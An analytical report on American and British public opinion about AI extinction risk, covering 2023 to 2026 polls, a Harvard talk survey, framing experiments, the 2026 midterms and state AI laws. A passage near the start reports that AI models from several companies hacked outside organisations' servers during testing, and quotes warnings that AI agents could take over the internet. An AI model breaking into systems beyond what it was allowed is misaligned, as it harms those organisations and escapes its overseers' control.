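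People who knew more about what AI can already do distinguished more sharply between reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Among the quarter of adults who scored highest on this knowledge, 79% considered extinction a good reason, compared with 66% for the transformation of human society and values. Among people who knew least, the figures were 48% and 50%. Fear of extinction may therefore be a more distinct motive for the highest scorers than for the public as a whole.

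## Do events and arguments change people's views?

In September 2026, several pollsters found widespread fear of AI just after a run of alarming news. The news may have caused some of that fear, but the polls are poor evidence that it did. Americans had been turning against AI since early 2025, and when Quinnipiac repeated a question it had asked before the news, the answers hardly changed. Experiments show more clearly that warnings can raise people's estimates of the danger, at least for about an hour.

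### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, for the Associated Press, that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

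Commentators disagreed about what to call these incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it anthropomorphizes the agents and obscures more important issues. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that security experts wanted tighter oversight rather than panic.

The warnings from inside the industry came in September. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. According to the Russian news site APN (2026), Evan Hubinger, a leading researcher still at Anthropic, backed him and said the company had no plan for ensuring that a superintelligence,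 an AI far more capable than people, would have the right goals. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, warned that most people could die if companies built a superintelligence without solving that problem.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Veiga, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his call. The next day, President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary.

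Politico's pollster started interviewing that same day. By the end of the month, CBS News, The Economist, the AP-NORC Center and Quinnipiac had also polled Americans about AI.

### Did opinion move in September?

The cleanest comparison is between two Quinnipiac University polls. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. If each poll had about 1,300 respondents, as Quinnipiac's May poll did, the margin of error on the change is at least 3.8 points. The share may have fallen by about six points or risen by about two, but a large rise is very unlikely.

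This question is about daily life, though, so the result is better evidence about the general mood than about fear of a catastrophe.

No earlier poll appears to have used the same wording as the questions more directly about catastrophe: Quinnipiac's about human survival, Politico's about the destruction of humanity, and CBS News's about AI models harming people on their own. Wording affects answers so much that comparing different questions could produce almost any trend.

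The summer's incidents may have made more people worry about autonomous agents, but most people in Quinnipiac's September poll still worried more about humans misusing AI.

YouGov's polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison of concern about extinction. In the spring, 45% of adults were concerned. The figures for liberals and conservatives published in September suggest that this had risen to about 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if the rise was real, the July break-ins could have caused it as easily as the September warnings.

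Polls taken before OpenAI's disclosure already showed much of the increase in pessimism. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to the 40% of 2023. According to Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 held this view. Pew Research Center also found growing concern among young adults in June, and YouGov's figure for extinction rose from 36% to 45% between late 2024 and spring 2026. YouGov's report in late September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly" is therefore as consistent with a rise that began in 2025 as with one that began with Coxon's resignation.

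Better evidence could come from a poll that was already under way when the news broke. A pollster who was interviewing in the second week of September could compare people who answered before Coxon's posts with those who answered just after. Little else would have had time to change, but the two groups might still differ, because people who answer a survey promptly are somewhat different from those who need reminders.

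The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability-based panel the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. These surveys are a good baseline for measuring change over a longer period. A third round would show how far opinion has moved since the summer and whether it was already moving at the same speed in the spring.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

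Polls that used the same wording before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 provide an older test of how warnings affect opinion. Since 2016, YouGov had been asking people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase*, 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% did in February 2022. About 15 months later, around the time of the statement, the figure was 17%, while no other threat on the list had gained.

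Even with only 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on that change would be about three points, so chance can't explain it. But ChatGPT also came out during those 15 months. Millions of people had tried a surprisingly capable chatbot by the time they read warnings that AI might kill them, and we can't tell from the British figures whether the chatbot or the warnings changed their views.

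The American results show the opposite. In early April 2023, before the statement, YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, and it asked again in November. The table is again based on the assumption that the answers are in YouGov's usual order.

| Concern that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 25% |
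| Not very concerned | 23% | 24% |
| Not at all concerned | 17% | 23% |
| Not sure | 13% | 11% |

Nearly six months after the heads of the leading AI companies had warned of extinction, the share of Americans who were not concerned about it at all had risen by six points. This was the largest change, about three times the margin of error before weighting.

The statement may still have had an effect that faded before November. The April figure may also have been unusually high, because a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in AI development less than two weeks earlier. Concern kept falling through 2024, which is consistent with concern rising after a burst of news and then subsiding. If so, the polls of September 2026 may have measured a temporary peak.

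A real disaster might have a more lasting effect than a warning. In a conversation published by The Argument in June 2026, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to the public. The magazine's evidence was that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule, and voters may have had other reasons to protect factory jobs. The events of 2026 are not a good test either, because the summer's break-ins affected companies' computers and most people would not have noticed them.

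### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

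Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience just before and just after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
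| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could change only by moving to another range, and a few people raising their estimates above 60% were enough to move it. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of people gave the same estimate both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

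The people who knew least beforehand changed most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' first estimates were similar to everyone else's, so their larger increase was not simply due to having more room to move up. A likelier explanation is that the others had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. If so, warnings lose force as they become familiar, and the tenth news story about extinction should change fewer minds than the first. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just found the talk eye-opening may have been more likely to say they had known little beforehand.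 The fall among experts came from two people and could easily be chance.

The audience was very different from the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the assumption about unimpeded companies probably raised it. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject may be unusually open to the argument, or they may already believe it so firmly that their views can't change much, so the study can't show whether a more typical audience would have moved more or less.

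The study also had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they felt that the speaker expected it. The surveys were anonymous, which would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. Soares had a stake in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

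The rise may also be overstated because 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been 6.4 × 89 / 129, or about 4.4 points. It would be smaller still if some of them had left because the talk made them more sceptical.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

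Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance.

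Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Because the assignment was random, they could attribute differences between the groups' later answers to the headlines, which was not possible in the Harvard study.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more than extinction did. So worrying more about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about another.

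This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, but an experiment on individual readers can't detect distraction in newspapers or legislatures. A newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a year. Lawmakers could spend a session on extinction and neglect discrimination even if every voter cared about both.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how long a headline's effect lasts. People usually answer this kind of survey minutes after reading the material. To measure a lasting effect, researchers would have to survey the same people weeks later without showing them the headlines again. The Harvard study had no such follow-up, and YouGov interviewed different people for each of its 2023 polls, so those polls give only a weak indication of how quickly fear fades.

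### When company leaders give the warning

When the head of an AI company warns that AI might kill everyone, people might be frightened, since he knows the technology well. They might trust him less, since he is building it anyway. Or they might take the warning as an advertisement for how powerful his products are.

Politico's September poll asked about the last possibility, and only 26% of respondents saw the warnings as marketing. Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because about a quarter of respondents chose neither sincerity nor marketing, and a person can think a warning is sincere without thinking it is correct. The poll also measured what people thought of the warnings in general, not whether hearing one makes them more suspicious.

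Coxon rejected the marketing explanation. According to APN, he insisted that Anthropic really was heading towards AI that improves itself. He complained that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone and carry on regardless. For anyone who accepts this, a leader's sincerity is a reason for distrust. Many people may agree, since 74% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If about half of the public thinks the leaders' warnings are sincere, at least 24% must think so and still distrust the leaders, though this is only a rough minimum because the two figures come from different polls.

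This evidence does not show that the warnings caused the distrust. The trust surveys by Gallup, Pew and Morning Consult all ended before September, and trust in businesses' use of AI had already fallen by May. The experiments also did not test a warning from a company leader. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines, and the Harvard audience heard from a critic of the industry.

Politicians' replies to warnings about AI could affect opinion as much as the warnings do. President Trump played down the need to restrain AI on the first day of interviews for Politico's poll. In the poll, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The gap was wider on a pause, with 44% of Trump's voters and 58% of Harris's agreeing that AI was now advanced enough to justify one. Trump may have reassured some of his supporters,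 but Democrats were already more worried than Republicans before he spoke, so the gap alone is no evidence that he did.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning from Amodei, from a researcher who has just resigned, or from a university scientist with no ties to the industry. Another group would read something unrelated. Everyone would then answer questions about the danger, the companies and the speaker's motives. If people take executives' warnings as marketing, Amodei's should raise fear less than the scientist's. If such warnings cause distrust, people who read Amodei's should trust AI companies less than those who read the unrelated text. Half of each group could also read a reply from a sceptic, since people who hear a warning outside an experiment usually hear someone dismiss it too.

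## Does public concern affect elections and laws?

Few people who fear an AI catastrophe treat AI as one of their most important political issues. In The Argument's poll from mid-2026, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

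That leaves about 2% of the 3,008 voters, or some 60 people, who expected extinction and also put AI in their top two. They made up about 7% of the 27% who expected extinction. Another 4% of voters ranked AI that highly but did not expect extinction, which is about 5.5% of the remaining 73%. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

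Rounding makes this comparison less certain. The true overlap could be between 1% and 3% of voters, so the share of people expecting extinction who put AI in their top two could be as low as 4%, below everyone else's, or as high as 11%, more than double everyone else's. Either way, at least about nine in ten of them left AI out.

These voters are alarmed about AI, but they give it less priority than other issues. The magazine's headline that they "don't care" goes too far, because a voter could care a great deal about AI and still rank it third.

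### Why do people who expect extinction rank AI so low?

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's impact in their own lives. Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimates fit this explanation, since more than twice as many Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. Many people who take the danger seriously may expect it long after the next election.

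Others may feel they can't do anything about it. In Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns that year, said voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". Voters may also have seen little difference between the parties on AI, in which case even frightened voters couldn't use the issue to choose a candidate. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough.

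Some of the 27% may have answered without much thought. People who tend to say yes to survey questions, for example, would have no particular reason to rank AI highly afterwards.

More pressing problems probably explain much of this too. In November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The list has only two places, so AI has to displace an issue people already worry about every week.

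If people rank AI low mainly because its risks seem remote, a visible disaster would raise its salience. If the main reason is that they feel powerless, a candidate with a believable plan could raise it without a disaster. The Argument's poll can't show which reason matters more, because it had no question about why people ranked the issues as they did.

### Was AI an issue in the 2026 midterms?

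Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, had helped shape key races. But voter surveys gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered.

| What the survey measured | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% |
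| AI was what drove my vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | Exit poll, November | 56% |

The NBC figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills reported the result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder said AI was the bottom option on its list. The exit poll figure comes from Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. The newsletter also reports that more voters cited other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

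These results are compatible because respondents to the first two surveys could choose only one issue, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices could also say that data centres mattered a lot. The 56% figure shows that AI had become a familiar grievance, which it was not in 2024, but it can't show how many people voted differently because of AI.

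CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. That doesn't follow from the vote alone, because Democrats were more opposed to begin with. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults from August, in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. Suppose that 30% of voters are Democrats, 40% independents and 30% Republicans, that members of each party all vote for it, and that independents split evenly whatever they think of data centres. Opponents would then make up

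0.3 × 76 + 0.4 × 67 + 0.3 × 52 ≈ 65% of voters,

and just over 55% of them would vote Democratic, even though data centres had not changed a single vote. CBS News itself found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republicans.

Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground contests, according to a Hart Research exit poll reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which publicised the poll, has an interest in the result, and a party can have the more popular position on an issue without gaining many votes from it.

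Local ballot measures are better evidence that people acted on their views, because voters were deciding only about data centres. Mills counts 41 such contests, of which opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. These places may not be typical of the country, because data centres were already controversial enough there to reach the ballot. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

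### Catastrophe, jobs or electricity bills?

Most opposition to data centres seems to be about their effects on people living nearby. In the Massachusetts survey, which asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, including noise. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports a national poll in September by the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute, in which 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

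Electricity prices may matter even more. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. That leaves at most about a quarter whose biggest concern was anything else, including a catastrophe.

Opposition to data centres may also reflect concern about AI as a whole, since people can vote on a building but not on how a company trains its next model. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the facilities, and that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had added to those anxieties. In Cygnal's focus groups, some participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance, concerns unrelated to water or noise. A pollster could test this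 by asking half of a sample about an AI data centre and the other half about a factory that uses as much electricity and water. The difference in opposition between the two groups would show roughly how much comes from AI itself.

Just before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, the technology most closely tied to extinction. But neither the exit poll nor Cygnal's survey separated concern about superintelligent AI from other concerns about AI, so there is no good evidence that fear of a catastrophe affected how people voted.

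### What candidates and their backers did

Candidates mostly talked about data centres too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had platforms that included hard-line positions against them. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements accused Graham of caring more about the president's data centre than the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

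It is hard to say whether campaigning on data centres helped Democrats. Reason notes that those who focused their advertising on the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so opposing them didn't set Democrats apart. Or candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the issue, and would have done worse whatever they advertised.

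Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters", based on their votes and public statements. It concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose. To support that, it would need to compare boosters with non-boosters in similar districts. If 13 in 15 of all Republicans in close races were boosters, then boosters lost no more often than the others. Newsweek's Senate figure of 60% is wrong. Two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores, which is 40%. Newsweek got 60% by including Graham, whom it counted because of the AI money behind her.

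AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies and partly between the industry and its critics. Super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

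Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. Legislators may have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

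The networks mostly avoided close races after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have preferred to help candidates who were sure to win and would soon vote on AI bills. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham.

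In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, backed the winner in all six of its races. Neither record is a good measure of public opinion on AI. Republicans generally did badly that year, and six races are too few to show whether the committee's cause was popular or it chose its candidates well.

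### From opinion to law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, about two weeks after the joint poll by AIPI and Dean Ball found 62% support. Both sides had cited polls during the campaign, and most showed a majority in favour. Newsom mentioned none of them in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous.

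Governor Newsom may have been able to veto a popular bill partly because few voters treat AI as a top issue. If only about 6% do, a governor who vetoes a bill that most voters like probably loses few votes, while the companies and investors who opposed the bill will remember what he did. Public opinion may still have had some influence. Newsom promised in his veto message to keep working on AI legislation, which he might not have done if the public had been indifferent or hostile to it.

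Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's liability for developers who fail to take reasonable care. Public opinion can't easily explain why Newsom rejected one bill and accepted the other, since most polls already showed majority support in 2024. The bill had changed more than public opinion had. SB 53 drew on the report of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Polls may have helped keep attention on the subject, but there is no clear evidence that they affected his decision.

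New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and supporters cited polls in its favour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53. If public opinion mattered, it probably helped the bill pass in some form but had little effect on the details. A governor can learn from a poll that voters like safety rules, but hardly anyone outside the negotiations has a view on which companies the law should cover or how large the fines should be.

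The main dispute in Washington has been over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium had circulated polls showing it was unpopular. But senators had also heard from Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties, who wanted to protect their states' powers. The vote was far more lopsided than public opinion, so polls can't have been the only reason for it.

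President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress to act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry super PACs aimed to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. The dispute over state laws was still unsettled after the midterms.

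The clearest signs that politicians respond to public opinion on AI involve data centres. Mills reports that two governors running for re-election, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of new data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen their private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. The Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI in the new Congress. But the same incentive could lead them to limit data-centre construction or protect households from higher electricity bills without regulating the safety of the most advanced models.

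### What officials themselves think

Politicians may also support regulation because they are worried themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023, after it came out.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
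| All officials: AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials: AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in officials' support for regulation is about three times the margin of error on the change. More than half of the officials already supported regulation in 2022, when few voters were thinking about AI, so public pressure can't fully explain their support. Officials and voters may have read the same news and reached similar conclusions.

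Research cited by Hatz and colleagues suggests that politicians can also influence voters, so a poll that matches a politician's position may partly reflect that politician's influence. The officials of the two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy.

The risks that most officials expected were surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%), none of which would be a catastrophe in itself. These officials also have no power over how companies build advanced models, and the survey is now more than three years old. The nearest equivalent for members of Congress is Newsweek's scorecard, which rated them from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' average ratings were close on safety and regulation but far apart on data centres (3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats). Newsweek based its ratings on votes and public statements,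 which may differ from members' private beliefs.

### Should lawmakers discount thin opinion?

Public opinion is thin when people know little about a subject and could easily change their minds. Support for SB 1047 varied so much with how pollsters described the bill that a legislator could reasonably refuse to treat any single poll result as an instruction from voters.

People also endorse policies before they have considered the details. The Argument found that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that people's answers depend on whether they imagine $15,000 a year or $50,000. Legislators have to choose the amount and fund it. Leaving such decisions to representatives may not solve this, because 52% of the local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately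 informed.

The opposing view is that weakly held opinions show which way people will turn once they can see the harm. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, in 2022, polls showed that ending it would be unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. A legislator who ignores weak opposition to AI today could face strong opposition after an accident. The comparison is imperfect, because Americans had argued about abortion for decades and many had firm views on it.

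Data centres are a closer test, and the results are mixed. In the Politico poll that Draeger described in February 2026, 37% would have supported a new data centre in their area and 28% would have opposed one. Three months later, Gallup found seven in ten opposed. The questions differed, and more than a third of people in the Politico poll took neither side, but a politician who relied on that poll's first result would have misjudged public opinion by November. Its follow-up questions were a better guide, with support falling to 23% if the data centre added $5 to a monthly electricity bill and to 12% if it added $50.

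Polls on issues people have thought little about may therefore be more useful to lawmakers when the questions include the harm or cost people would face. For AI safety laws, that would mean asking about accidents and also about delayed products, lost investment or China taking the lead in AI.

Waiting for public opinion to settle is also riskier for some harms than for others. A town can reject a second data centre after living beside the first, but if AI caused a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population, voters would form firm views about the risk too late to prevent it. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to assess the danger themselves, and would have one even if polls showed that nobody was worried.
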